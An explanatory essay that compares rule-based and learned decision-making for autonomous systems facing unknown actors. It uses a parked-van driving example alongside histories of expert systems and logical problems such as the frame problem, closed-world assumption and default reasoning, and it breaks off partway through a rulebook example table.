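# Rule-based and data-driven AI for decisions among unknown actors

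## Rules, learning and unknown actors

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and software agents act among people and machines that their designers never met. Engineers have two broad ways to make such systems decide what to do. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions, priorities or cost functions that determine each decision. The classic examples are the expert systems of the 1970s, which drew conclusions from if-then rules. In a data-driven system, an algorithm sets the parameters that determine each decision, either by fitting them to examples or by trial and error. Either way, the result is a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020), a call for a common engineering foundation for autonomous systems, draws the same contrast between "model-based" systems (its term for rule-based ones), whose behaviour designers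 prescribe, and data-driven systems, whose behaviour is inferred from observations.

The choice between rule-based and data-driven AI matters most when the system meets unknown actors, whose type, aims or behavior the designers did not know when they built it. An actor is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a driver, a pedestrian, an intruder in a computer network or another program.

### One loop and a parked van

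When a car approaches a van parked on a residential street, someone hidden behind the van may step out. The car's software has to perceive the scene, represent it, predict what others will do, choose a path and speed, act, and then start again. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, put one cycle at around a tenth of a second for safe driving.

Perceiving means turning camera images and radar echoes into statements such as "van, stationary, 30 metres ahead". Engineers usually use machine learning for this step because it is very hard to specify in pixels what a van looks like from every side and in every light. Sifakis and Harel call neural networks the best current technology for it.

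The car then needs a record of where the van is, how fast everything is moving and which part of the road is free. A written record relies on a domain model, an explicit description of the kinds of things in an environment, their properties and how they change. In Sifakis and Harel's proposed design, a store of concepts holds entries like "car" and "pedestrian", along with facts such as the top speed of a given type of car. A learned system may or may not keep an internal equivalent. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a case in which one vehicle completely hid another actor from the cameras. SparseDrive, a learned planner, stopped tracking the actor once it was out of sight and planned a path across the route the actor then took. Papais's system kept a hypothesis about the hidden actor and left more room.

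*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a hand-written planner that makes the crude assumption that every vehicle in view will keep its present speed. A learned predictor would instead extrapolate from recorded tracks of real road users. Since the constant-speed assumption doesn't help with vehicles out of view, the planner always keeps a second plan ready to brake as hard as possible after one planning cycle of 0.2 seconds. In a simulated test with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest of a hill, the car with this fallback stopped in time.

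A written rule for choosing speed fits the van almost exactly. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) programmed a simulated car to slow at 2 m/s², reach 4 m/s before its bumper is level with the near end of the parked vehicle, and hold that speed. If a pedestrian appears, the car carries on for half a second, to represent reaction time, and then brakes at a constant rate of at most 8 m/s².

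Suppose the pedestrian comes into view when the car is *d* seconds away at 4 m/s, a distance of 4*d* metres. The half-second reaction delay uses 2 of those metres and a safety margin takes 1, so 4*d* − 3 metres remain for braking. Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *s* requires a deceleration of *v*²/2*s*, which is 8/(4*d* − 3) m/s² here. With 2 seconds of warning the car needs a mild 1.6 m/s². With 1.1 seconds it needs 5.7 m/s², which is hard braking. Most of the protection comes from slowing down before it is clear whether anyone is there. If the car had approached at 8 m/s and the same pedestrian had appeared 4.4 metres ahead, the reaction delay would have used 4 of those metres, leaving too little distance for any brakes to stop the car.

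The last step, turning the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, is the least disputed. Sifakis and Harel count it among the goals that established control theory can already meet.

A car that gets past the van will therefore usually contain both written and learned components. *IDDMBSE* (2026), a paper on systems engineering, describes modern robots as combining written planners and controllers with learned perception and policies. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, found much the same division, with learned sensing and mostly conventional software for planning. Some planners, however, are trained by reinforcement learning, and Nvidia has built an experimental car in which a single learned system handles everything from sensing to control. Such mixtures of written and learned components are commonly called hybrid systems. It is often unclear which parts of a hybrid system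 should be written and which learned. Harel and colleagues think reading traffic signs can be wholly learned and staying under a known speed limit can be written. Lane-keeping could be written for a clean, well-marked highway and learned for a road covered in sand, but then the car needs a way to decide which road it is on, and engineers must again choose whether that decision should be written or learned.

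### Copying the rule

Imitation learning fits a policy to the recorded decisions of people or other experts. Luo and colleagues used their own written rule as the expert. They rebuilt real street scenes in 3D from driving recordings, inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, and used the rule to control the driving. They then trained existing driving networks on the resulting camera views, with the rule's path as the correct answer.

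The networks learned roughly half of the demonstrated behavior. For AutoVLA, a network that takes in images and instructions and outputs a path, the score for slowing down ahead of the parked vehicle rose from 0.100 to 0.575, but the score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.090 to 0.115. Copying code reproduces every rule in it, while training a network to imitate examples doesn't guarantee that it will learn everything they show. The result also depends on what the examples leave out. When Luo and colleagues removed the training scenes in which nobody steps out, a second network, ReCogDrive, learned to brake a lot. Its collision-free rate was 0.944 instead of 0.751, but its progress on streets with no pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224.

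Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, such as a large penalty for hitting anyone and a small bonus for each metre gained. It doesn't require demonstrations of the right behaviour, but someone has to choose the reward values. LAW, a third network in the same experiments, was originally trained on recorded driving, but its behaviour before retraining illustrates the risk of choosing them badly. It never hit a pedestrian in the simulated drives, but it hardly moved and never got past the parked vehicle, so a reward that counted only collisions would have given it a perfect score.

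Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Luo and colleagues created one deliberately by testing AutoVLA on pedestrian scenes that were absent from the original recordings. Before retraining, its collision-free rate was 0.261. They reasonably point out that a low score was to be expected and does not reflect the network's performance on its usual benchmarks. The result still matters for safety, because cars can encounter pedestrians behind vans on real roads.

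That figure comes from an open-loop test, which gives a policy fixed observations and checks its answers against a recording or, here, a scripted scene, without carrying out the answers. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what it meets next. The two tests can give very different results. Retraining on the rule's examples raised AutoVLA's open-loop collision-free rate to 0.579, but when the retrained network drove in simulation, its pedestrian collision rate rose from 0.356 to 0.749. The usual explanation is that a small error in speed or position produces a view absent from the training examples, which makes the next decision worse. Two rounds of further training in closed loop reduced the collision rate to 0.123.

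ReCogDrive showed no such reversal in simulation; open-loop training alone cut its collision rate from 0.436 to 0.098. On a test track, with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy, the version with only open-loop training passed safely in 4 of 5 trials. The version with added closed-loop training passed safely in only 2 of 5, although it had done much better in simulation. Luo and colleagues suspect that the closed-loop training favoured the first moment of each plan at the expense of the rest. Five trials per version are very few, but the results are a reason to consider that real streets can differ from a simulator too.

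### Three ways of not knowing an actor

An open environment is one in which objects, actors and events can appear that the domain model or the training data does not contain. Rueß and Burton describe it from the engineer's side, as an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Streets are open environments. "Unknown" covers several different situations the van can face, and what helps in one may be useless in another.

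Sometimes the domain model includes the actor's type, but the system has not identified it. For example, a shape moving behind the van's rear window could be an adult, a child or a cyclist, all of which are in the model. In the extreme case, someone is standing entirely out of sight. The system then needs more information, whether from another camera, a better angle or a slower approach. Harel and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle on a factory floor that sends a picture of an unfamiliar object to a server, which may return a name that the vehicle's existing rules cover.

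In other cases the system can tell what kind of actor it faces but not what the actor intends. Suppose a woman is standing in full view by the van's front bumper, looking at her phone. No sensor measures whether she is about to cross, and a sharper image would help little. The sensible response is to pick a speed that is tolerable whether or not she crosses. A rule-based planner can do this with explicit cases, and a learned planner can do it with probabilities.

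Some actors are of a kind that the model does not include. Suppose that a knee-high delivery robot rolls down a ramp from the van's side door, and that neither the concept store nor the training data contains delivery robots. Weighing the known possibilities carefully does not help, because none of them is correct. A classifier that must divide its confidence among "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "dog" will settle on one of them, and if it picks "dog", the predictor will predict that the robot will move like a dog. Rueß and Burton call the gaps that such unforeseen conditions leave in a specification "ontological" uncertainty. Sifakis and Harel list adding new concepts to the store at run time as a requirement for autonomous systems, but they do not implement it.

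A self-driving car can decide to brake for a solid object in its lane without identifying it. Identification starts to matter when the car has to predict what the object will do next.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Harel and colleagues trace the unpredictability of these environments to several causes. Developers have little control over the surroundings, and many of the people in them are "neither users nor operators" of the machine, with no training and no agreement to take part. New kinds of objects and events keep appearing after the system is deployed, and all of these elements, old and new, combine. Ten yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as rain, a parked van or a child nearby, allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion, even without counting distances and speeds. A developer may therefore have thought hard about every feature but considered almost none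 of the combinations.

Most of their examples are situations that human drivers deal with routinely: motorcyclists weaving through traffic, a police officer's hand signals, a badly marked diversion, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop.

The preprint of *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) lists people who systematically search for a system's weak points as one more cause. A rare coincidence stays rare as long as nobody tries to make it happen, but a person who has found a trick that stops the car can repeat it every day. Harel and colleagues also raise the possibility that ordinary pedestrians, without any malice, will take more liberties with autonomous vehicles than with human drivers. If so, a car that reliably yields to anyone near a parked van could encourage people to step out, and the traffic it meets would then differ from the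 traffic its designers studied.

These arguments rest on examples, without measurements. They give good reason to think that any list of situations will have gaps, but they don't establish how often a car will encounter a situation that isn't listed or how much harm will follow, which a regulator would want to know.

### What neither method would fix

The preprint also contains an objection to comparing rules with learning at all. Harel and colleagues claim that many of the difficulties would remain if engineers used only conventional, written programs, or if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, including accuracy, explanation and proofs of correctness.

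The van makes this plausible, because someone has to decide how much to delay the passengers to reduce the chance of hitting a person who probably isn't there. With a hand-written rule, that decision goes into the figure of 4 m/s. With reinforcement learning it goes into the reward, and with imitation learning it goes into the choice of which drivers to copy. Better tools don't remove the need for this decision, and the people involved may disagree about it. In an example from the 2020 paper, the owner of a chemical plant wants the delivery vehicle to roll carefully through a stop sign when the load is very urgent, but the manufacturer, worried about liability, has programmed strict obedience. Problems can also arise between machines that are each working properly. Sifakis and Harel mention four vehicles that reach a four-way stop together, follow the right-of-way rule to the letter, and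 wait for each other indefinitely.

Rueß and Burton draw a similar distinction that is easier to apply. They separate safety problems that come from the difficulty of the task from those that come from the particular technique, and ask engineers to be clear about which they mean. Under this distinction, the objection narrows the comparison but does not rule it out. AutoVLA's failure to learn the second half of the braking rule is a problem with the technique, since a car following the written rule brakes every time its software registers a pedestrian. Choosing the approach speed is a problem with the task, because a car whose network perfectly copied a rule for passing the van at 8 m/s would hit the same pedestrians as a car following the rule itself.

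## How rules are obtained and maintained

Luo and colleagues could write their rule for the parked van in a few lines because it covers a single situation. A system that does a whole job needs hundreds or thousands of rules, and people have to find them, write them down and keep them correct as the job changes. The builders of expert systems did this work from the 1970s on, and some of them published detailed records of it.

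### Match, choose, act, repeat

Many expert systems were production systems, which have three parts. Working memory holds the facts of the current case, rule memory holds the if-then rules, and a program called the interpreter applies the rules to the facts. In each cycle the interpreter compares every rule's conditions with working memory, chooses one of the rules that match, and carries out its action, which usually adds or changes a fact. Other rules may then match, so the interpreter repeats the cycle until no rule is left to apply.

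When several rules match, the interpreter needs a way to choose. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of a program that configured computers, says the program relied heavily on a "special case" strategy. If one rule matches certain facts and another matches the same facts plus more, the interpreter chooses the second, on the assumption that someone wrote it for this particular situation.

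Take a car that comes up behind another vehicle and has three rules:

1. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, wait behind it.
2. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and parked, pass it at 4 m/s.
3. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and empty, record that it is parked.

Suppose the vehicle is an empty van. Working memory starts with the facts "stationary" and "empty". Rules 1 and 3 match, and the interpreter picks rule 3 because it uses both facts. Rule 3 adds "parked" to working memory, so rule 2 also matches in the second cycle. Rule 3 cannot fire again on the same facts, and rule 2 is more specific than rule 1, so the interpreter picks rule 2 and the car passes at 4 m/s. If the vehicle is instead an ambulance whose crew are wheeling a patient out across the lane, only rule 1 matches, and the car correctly waits.

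The engineers then discover that the car will sit for ten minutes behind a delivery van while the driver carries boxes indoors. They add a fourth rule:

4. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and someone is unloading it, record that it is parked.

Rule 4 is true, and it fixes the problem with the delivery van. But the next time the car meets the ambulance, the system applies rule 4 and correctly records the ambulance as parked. Rule 2 then overrides rule 1, and the car drives past while the crew are in the road. The earlier decision was right only because the system had no record that the ambulance was parked. Rule 2 needs repair, but nobody changed it. An attentive engineer might foresee this with four rules, but nobody can check every combination of several thousand rules by eye.

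### Getting rules out of experts

Knowledge acquisition is the work of turning what experts know into rules. The development of McDermott's program R1 was typical. The computer maker Digital Equipment let customers choose among some 400 components for its VAX-11/780, so most orders were one of a kind. R1 had to check each order, add any missing parts and work out where everything should go.

In December 1978, McDermott spent several days at Digital conducting interviews for R1. An engineer there had already divided the task into subtasks, and McDermott went home with two configuration manuals. About three person-months of work produced a prototype with 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He then had R1 configure test orders, and Digital's experts looked for mistakes. For each mistake, they discussed with him when R1's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. One mistake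 often produced several rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations. McDermott had guessed that the prototype contained about half the knowledge it needed, but by September 1979 R1 had 750 rules, so the special situations had needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

The experts did not know how much they had left out. For two of the subtasks, they swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. They were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures.

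Compton and Jansen studied the maintenance of GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for a clinical laboratory. They argued that experts justify their decisions but never report how they reach them. The justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and sufficient in that context, but problems arise when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule. Kang, Preston and Compton add in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that experts are usually good at judging cases but poor at stating their knowledge in the abstract.

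Drivers may not mention every reason behind their decisions until a specific case brings it up. A driver who is asked why she slowed down for a parked van may say that someone could have stepped out. If she is then asked why she did not slow down for the next one, she may say that it stood against a long wall with no door. Both answers are true, but she would probably not have mentioned walls if the second van had never come up.

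A written rule for interpreting a measurement needs exact cutoffs. *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule file, classifies a thyroid-stimulating hormone value as borderline high if it is above 6 and below 10. A doctor, by contrast, might treat 5.9 and 6.1 alike, or differently in two patients.

Obtaining and maintaining rules takes so much time from people who are already in demand that researchers began to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

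### Keeping the rules correct

GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984. By about 1990 it had some 650 rules for sixty diagnoses and produced around 6,000 interpretations a year, but it had become hard to maintain. Most of those rules served a minority of patients. A program that never made a diagnosis would have been right in 77.3% of the thyroid cases that Kang and colleagues used for their experiments.

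In October and November 1979, six experts examined R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that human configurers did not work out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Between May and December, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. On those figures, wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of orders. McDermott explained that R1 had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and that the 50 test orders could not have revealed much about the rest.

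R1 grew from about 500 rules in June 1980, after a rewrite had removed redundant ones, to about 850 in December. Only about 100 of the new rules supplied missing knowledge that problem reports had exposed. The others met new demands. For instance, McDermott had designed R1 to complete any order that lacked necessary parts, as about 20% did. The rules worked as he intended, but he had misunderstood the job, because the factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. It therefore could not use R1's answer for those orders.

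Digital renamed the program XCON and kept extending it. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that by then the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, and Digital had split the rules into modules so that people could specialise.

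The rule format did not cause the annual turnover. Wright and colleagues built a configurator for AT&T's telephone equipment in a quite different language and found that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast. Under Rueß and Burton's distinction, the turnover came from the task, while the growing difficulty of each change came at least partly from the technique. The task was also more predictable than driving, because computer components do not choose their own actions and Digital decided which components existed. A car's designers cannot control what appears on the road. Difficulty has been reported at a far smaller scale in medicine, where the publisher BMJ writes that clinical rule bases become difficult to manage at hundreds of rules, although it does so in a white paper promoting its own alternative.

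GARVAN-ES1 and XCON both had narrow jobs, whereas the Cyc project set out to write down the common knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presents this as a way to deal with brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail on problems that their builders did not foresee. A second article titled *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that by 1995 the project had taken a person-century of effort, and its staff had written about a million assertions by hand, covering some 100,000 general concepts. They had to spell out things that textbooks omit because every reader knows them. For example, Lenat notes that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

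Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions by 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives examples of what Cyc contained: an apple falls when someone lets go of it, an apple is not bigger than a person, and nobody can throw an apple into space. A company called Lucid had begun to sell the system. Lenat said this was partly because of Cyc's "doneness", since most of what remained to be added belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. The apple examples show the kind of conclusion Cyc could reach, but they give little indication of how often a new problem would need an assertion that nobody had written, which was the problem Cyc was supposed to solve. Language models have since become another source of common knowledge.

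### Corrections as exceptions

Compton and Jansen concluded from GARVAN-ES1 that each piece of knowledge should be kept in the context in which the expert gave it. Their method, ripple-down rules, adds each correction as an exception to the rule that failed.

Kang and colleagues describe the procedure for a version that can reach several conclusions about one case. When the expert sees a wrong conclusion and supplies the right one, the program places a new rule beneath the rule that gave the wrong conclusion, so that the interpreter checks the new rule only after the old one has matched. The program then lists the differences between the new case and a stored case that also reaches the new rule, and the expert picks the differences that matter as the rule's conditions. If the new rule would still match a stored case with a different correct conclusion, the program prompts the expert for another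 condition. Once no such case remains, the program stores the new case to test later corrections.

The car could have started with only rule 1 and a stored case of a car queueing at traffic lights. When the car waits behind the delivery van, the expert says that it should pass. The program lists how the van differs from the queueing car, and the expert picks "someone is unloading it". This becomes the condition for an exception under rule 1. The exception cannot affect the queueing car, because nobody is unloading that car. Engineers don't have to work out how the new rule will interact with the rest of the system.

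The method made rules much quicker to write. GARVAN-ES1's developers reported that rebuilding the system this way left about 550 simpler rules and let them add about ten rules an hour instead of two a day. PEIRS, a later system that added clinical interpretations to chemical pathology reports, went into routine use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800. Kang and colleagues say that an expert added all of them without help from a programmer. At Digital, new maintenance staff had needed about three months to become proficient in R1's rule language.

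Ripple-down rules would not have saved the ambulance crew, though. The program stores the cases that led to corrections, and it would not have stored the ambulance because the car had handled it correctly from the start. The exception for vehicles that someone is unloading would send the car past the ambulance just as rule 4 did. An expert could add an exception to that exception only after the car had made the mistake and somebody had noticed. The stored ambulance case would then guard against the same mistake.

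Relying on an expert to notice exceptions may be acceptable in a laboratory, where a pathologist can read a report before it reaches a patient, but nobody reviews the decisions of a car on a public street before it acts. Reviewers can also be wrong, and some of the problem reports about R1 were misunderstandings. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes work on a program that would recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. The expert would then have fewer exceptions to notice but would still have to supply the answers. New kinds of exception would also keep turning up, more for logical reasons than because anyone had been careless.

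### What written rules do well

Despite this maintenance, rules have advantages, the most obvious being that engineers can trace a decision. A log of the ambulance incident would show rule 4 firing and then rule 2, and an engineer could find the fault within minutes. When AutoVLA failed to learn the second half of the braking rule, Luo and colleagues could measure the failure, but they could not read from the network what it had learned instead.

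Engineers can also deliberately change a single rule, for example by editing one number to raise the car's passing speed from 4 to 5 m/s. McDermott reports that adding two unplanned abilities to R1 took about 150 new rules and virtually no change to the existing ones. He was describing a program with fewer than 1,000 rules, and XCON's later history suggests that such changes do not stay this easy. Better tools can help. The language AT&T used automatically flags many contradictions, such as an order that puts more circuit packs on a shelf than the shelf has slots. It could not have caught the ambulance problem, because the four rules don't contradict one another.

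Rules also don't need examples of a rare event. Luo and colleagues wrote their braking rule without any recordings of a pedestrian stepping out from behind that van. An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives some idea of how much this helps. They built ripple-down systems from three sets of cases, using a program in place of the human expert, and compared them with Induct, a program that learns rules directly from data. On chess positions, the ripple-down systems made fewer errors while cases were scarce, but Induct caught up after seeing about 40% of the data and was marginally ahead after large numbers of cases. The stand-in expert had an unfair advantage, because its knowledge came from the whole data set, including the cases in the final test. When it chose conditions at random, the ripple-down systems no longer matched Induct.

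## Why written conditions do not cover every situation

R1's experts kept discovering conditions they had left out, although they knew the job well and their own company made the components. Logicians had the same difficulty without interviewing anyone. They tried to describe exactly and completely what happens when somebody moves an object or starts a car, so that a program could deduce the consequences. They found three separate gaps, all of which can be illustrated with a single room.

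### A television and two air ducts

Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* describes a room with a television on the bottom shelf of a bookcase, a caged bird on the top shelf and two air ducts under the floor, one beneath a plant. A program stores these as facts, such as on(tv, bottom-shelf) and on(plant, duct2). It also stores constraints that are always true: an object can be in only one place, anything standing on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. At the start, the room is not stuffy. The only action, move(x, l), has one stated result, the new fact on(x, l).

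After a robot performs move(tv, duct1), its program can deduce that the television is on duct 1, but not that the bird is still on the top shelf, because no rule states that moving a television leaves birds where they are. The AI pioneer John McCarthy identified this difficulty, called the frame problem, in the 1960s. Writing out what each action leaves unchanged can take one statement for every pair of an action and a fact. Twenty actions and 500 facts would need up to 10,000 statements, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to think of writing down.

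A blanket rule that everything else stays as it was would shorten the description but give the wrong answer in this room, because the television now blocks one duct and the plant blocks the other, so the air goes stale. The ramification problem is the difficulty of stating such indirect effects. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, treats it as the dual of the frame problem, which concerns the facts that remain true after an action rather than those that must change. Engineers could add "and the room may become stuffy" to the rule for moving things, but Ginsberg and Smith point out that the number of possible indirect effects grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain.

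In their own method, the program works out the effects itself. It adds the new fact and then keeps as many of the old ones as the constraints allow. Here two answers meet that definition equally well. The program can give up "the room is not stuffy", or it can keep that fact and give up "the plant is on duct 2". The method accepts only what both answers share, so the program can no longer determine whether the room is stuffy or where the plant is. A person would know that the room becomes stuffy and the plant stays where it is, but someone has to give the program that knowledge as well.

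Moving the television may also fail because it is bolted to the shelf or its cable is too short. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that could prevent an action from working. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. This requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and somebody will always think of another requirement.

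Ginsberg and Smith divide this problem into three difficulties. There may be too many conditions to write down, there may be too many to check each time, and some may be impossible to express in the program's vocabulary. They offer a solution to the first two difficulties but not the third. The third matters a great deal for unknown actors, because nobody can write "unless a delivery robot is coming down the ramp" in a language with no term for delivery robots.

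Even their solution needs a person's help. They let the program derive obstacles from general constraints instead of listing each one themselves. For example, from the rule that two things cannot be in the same place, the program can infer that moving a block to an occupied spot will fail. But a strong enough robot arm would knock the other block aside and succeed. The constraint is the same in both cases, so a person has to mark, for each action, which constraints can stop it. On a street, the marking would depend on other people. Two vehicles cannot occupy the same piece of road, but that constraint doesn't determine whether a van pulling out will wait for a passing car or make it stop.

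### When a missing record becomes a "no"

Databases can save a great deal of writing by treating whatever is not stated or derivable as false, a convention that Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the closed-world assumption. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and four recorded pairs of who teaches whom. Since there are twelve possible pairs, a complete description needs eight more statements about who does not teach whom. Without them, we can't use ordinary logic to conclude that any particular teacher doesn't teach student B. Under the closed-world assumption, the teachers who don't teach B are simply those not recorded as teaching B.

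Reiter acknowledges that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but he thinks that most applications meet this condition. An airline does, because it decides which flights exist, so a flight that it hasn't scheduled doesn't exist.

A car approaching the parked van has no such authority over the street. Its perception software records "van, stationary, 30 metres ahead". The planner then searches the record for a pedestrian near the car's path and finds none. If the programmers wrote the search in the usual way, it returns "false" when it finds no entry, and this triggers a rule whose condition is "no pedestrian near the path". The car then behaves as if nobody is there, although it has established only that the record contains no pedestrian near its path. The record would be the same if the pavement were empty, if the van were hiding someone, or if the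 software had misclassified a person as a signpost.

The closed-world assumption can also cause contradictions when knowledge is partial. Suppose the software detects movement behind the van and records that a pedestrian or a cyclist is there. It cannot prove either one, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter shows that this cannot happen in a consistent database containing only plain facts and if-then rules with single conclusions. Engineers can avoid the contradiction by banning "or", but then the software must choose between pedestrian and cyclist before it has evidence of which is there.

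A better fix is to record which areas the sensors have covered, so that the planner can distinguish between occupied, empty and unseen areas. The planner still has to decide how to act when an area is unseen, and treating every unseen patch of pavement as occupied would leave the car stuck behind the first van that blocked its view.

### Assuming that things are normal

People handle this by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot represent that habit because it is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Default reasoning drops this property. A default has the form "if A holds, and nothing known rules out B, conclude B". *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) describes such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default like "a parked vehicle stays parked" lets the car plan its path past the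 van, and when the van's indicator starts to flash, the car no longer concludes that the van will stay parked.

McCarthy's circumscription achieves a similar result in a different way. It is a rule for conjecturing that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. In the room, engineers would write that the television ends up on duct 1 unless something prevents the move, and then list the preventers they know of, such as a bolt or an occupied destination. The program circumscribes "prevents", which means it assumes that nothing prevents the move except what the listed statements imply. If none of the listed preventers applies, the program goes ahead, so the engineers don't have to rule out every other possible obstacle in writing.

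This lets engineers add a preventer later without changing the rest of the rule, but it doesn't supply the preventers they forgot. McCarthy says that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that the result also depends on the terms people chose to describe the world. In a puzzle about crossing a river by boat, a solver may take it as given that there is no bridge, but he says that at a real river this is only a hypothesis.

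McCarthy objects to using probabilities as a seemingly simpler alternative, because people settle on the normal picture before they have thought of the bridge or the sea monster, let alone estimated its probability. This is a good objection for things nobody has thought of, but it is much weaker for a pedestrian behind a van, which driving engineers have already thought of and whose frequency somebody could measure.

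Someone also has to choose the defaults, and the right choice depends on what the conclusion is for. McCarthy imagines a traveller who wants to catch a train from a platform across the tracks. She should take the footbridge if a train might be coming, so it would be dangerous to assume there is no train just because she can't see one. But assuming there is a train whenever there may be one is also a bad default, because she would conclude that she was too late and go home. She needs to act as if a train could be there without believing that one is, and the car at the van is in much the same position. McCarthy concedes that circumscription might not handle the train case satisfactorily.

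Defaults also interfere with each other. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that defaults that look harmless individually can together produce unwanted conclusions, and that people then have to rewrite the defaults. For example, one reasonable default is that a person standing at a pedestrian crossing is about to cross, and another is that a person standing at a bus stop is about to stay put. At a bus stop beside a crossing, both apply. R1's strategy of preferring the more specific rule does not resolve the conflict, because neither default is a special case of the other. Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, argues that such conflicts are unavoidable. In his view, a default expresses a preference among conclusions as well as a way of reaching them, so conflicting defaults are conflicting preferences. An engineer who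 gives priority to the crossing default is deciding that an unnecessary stop is less bad than an injured pedestrian. Most people would agree, but that is a judgment about harm, which no theorem about defaults contains.

### A following distance in temporal logic

Traffic law looks more promising than common sense because lawmakers have already written it down, but its wording can still be too imprecise to turn into formulas that a computer can check. German road traffic regulations require a driver, as a rule, to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, and they forbid the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues (2020) formalized motorway rules of this kind in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* and tested the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. To make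 the rules precise enough, they also drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions.

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the last few seconds" to ordinary logic. In simplified form, the distance rule becomes:

always (same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead ∧ ¬ recent cut-in → gap ≥ safe distance)

The safe distance still needs a definition. Let the following car travel at *v*, react after *t* seconds and brake at *a*, while the leading car travels at *u* and brakes at *b*. A common version compares their stopping distances:

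safe distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *u*²/2*b*

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the following car takes half a second to react, it needs a distance of 15 metres. The regulation's word "suddenly" has become a figure for the leading car's braking, and raising that figure from 8 to 10 m/s² nearly doubles the distance, to 26.25 metres. If the leading car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the last term becomes zero and the following car needs 71.25 metres. An engineer has to decide whether the rule is meant to cover that case.

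The other terms need decisions too. "Same lane" is unclear when a car straddles two lanes during a lane change. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions without listing them. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote one exception, the recent cut-in, into the formula. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the following car has broken the distance rule through no action of its own, so the formula allows it a fixed period, which somebody has to set, to restore the gap.

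The cut-in also brings the two halves of the regulation into conflict. Restoring the gap immediately would take hard braking, but the driver behind is entitled to expect no hard braking without a compelling reason. An engineer has to decide whether a cut-in, or a hedgehog on the road, is a compelling reason. The engineer can list the reasons that courts have accepted so far, but that list can always be extended, like McCarthy's list of things that can go wrong with a rowboat.

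The formula is still useful. Once people have chosen the numbers, a program can check thousands of recorded vehicles against it and give the same verdict every time. Anyone who disagrees can point to the term they would change, whereas two lawyers arguing over the original sentence might not find out where they disagree. However, the formula is one reading of the law, and a judge isn't bound by it.

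### Deciding which rule to break

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. For example, a broken-down van may block a narrow lane beside a solid line that the car may not cross. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Frazzoli and colleagues (2019) describe a method for such conflicts, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and people rank the rules by priority. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-priority rule less.

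Suppose the car has three ways of dealing with the van, with these violations (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Collision | Shortfall from 1 m clearance | Distance over solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | none | 0 | 0 | 600 s |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | none | 0.6 m | 0 | 5 s |
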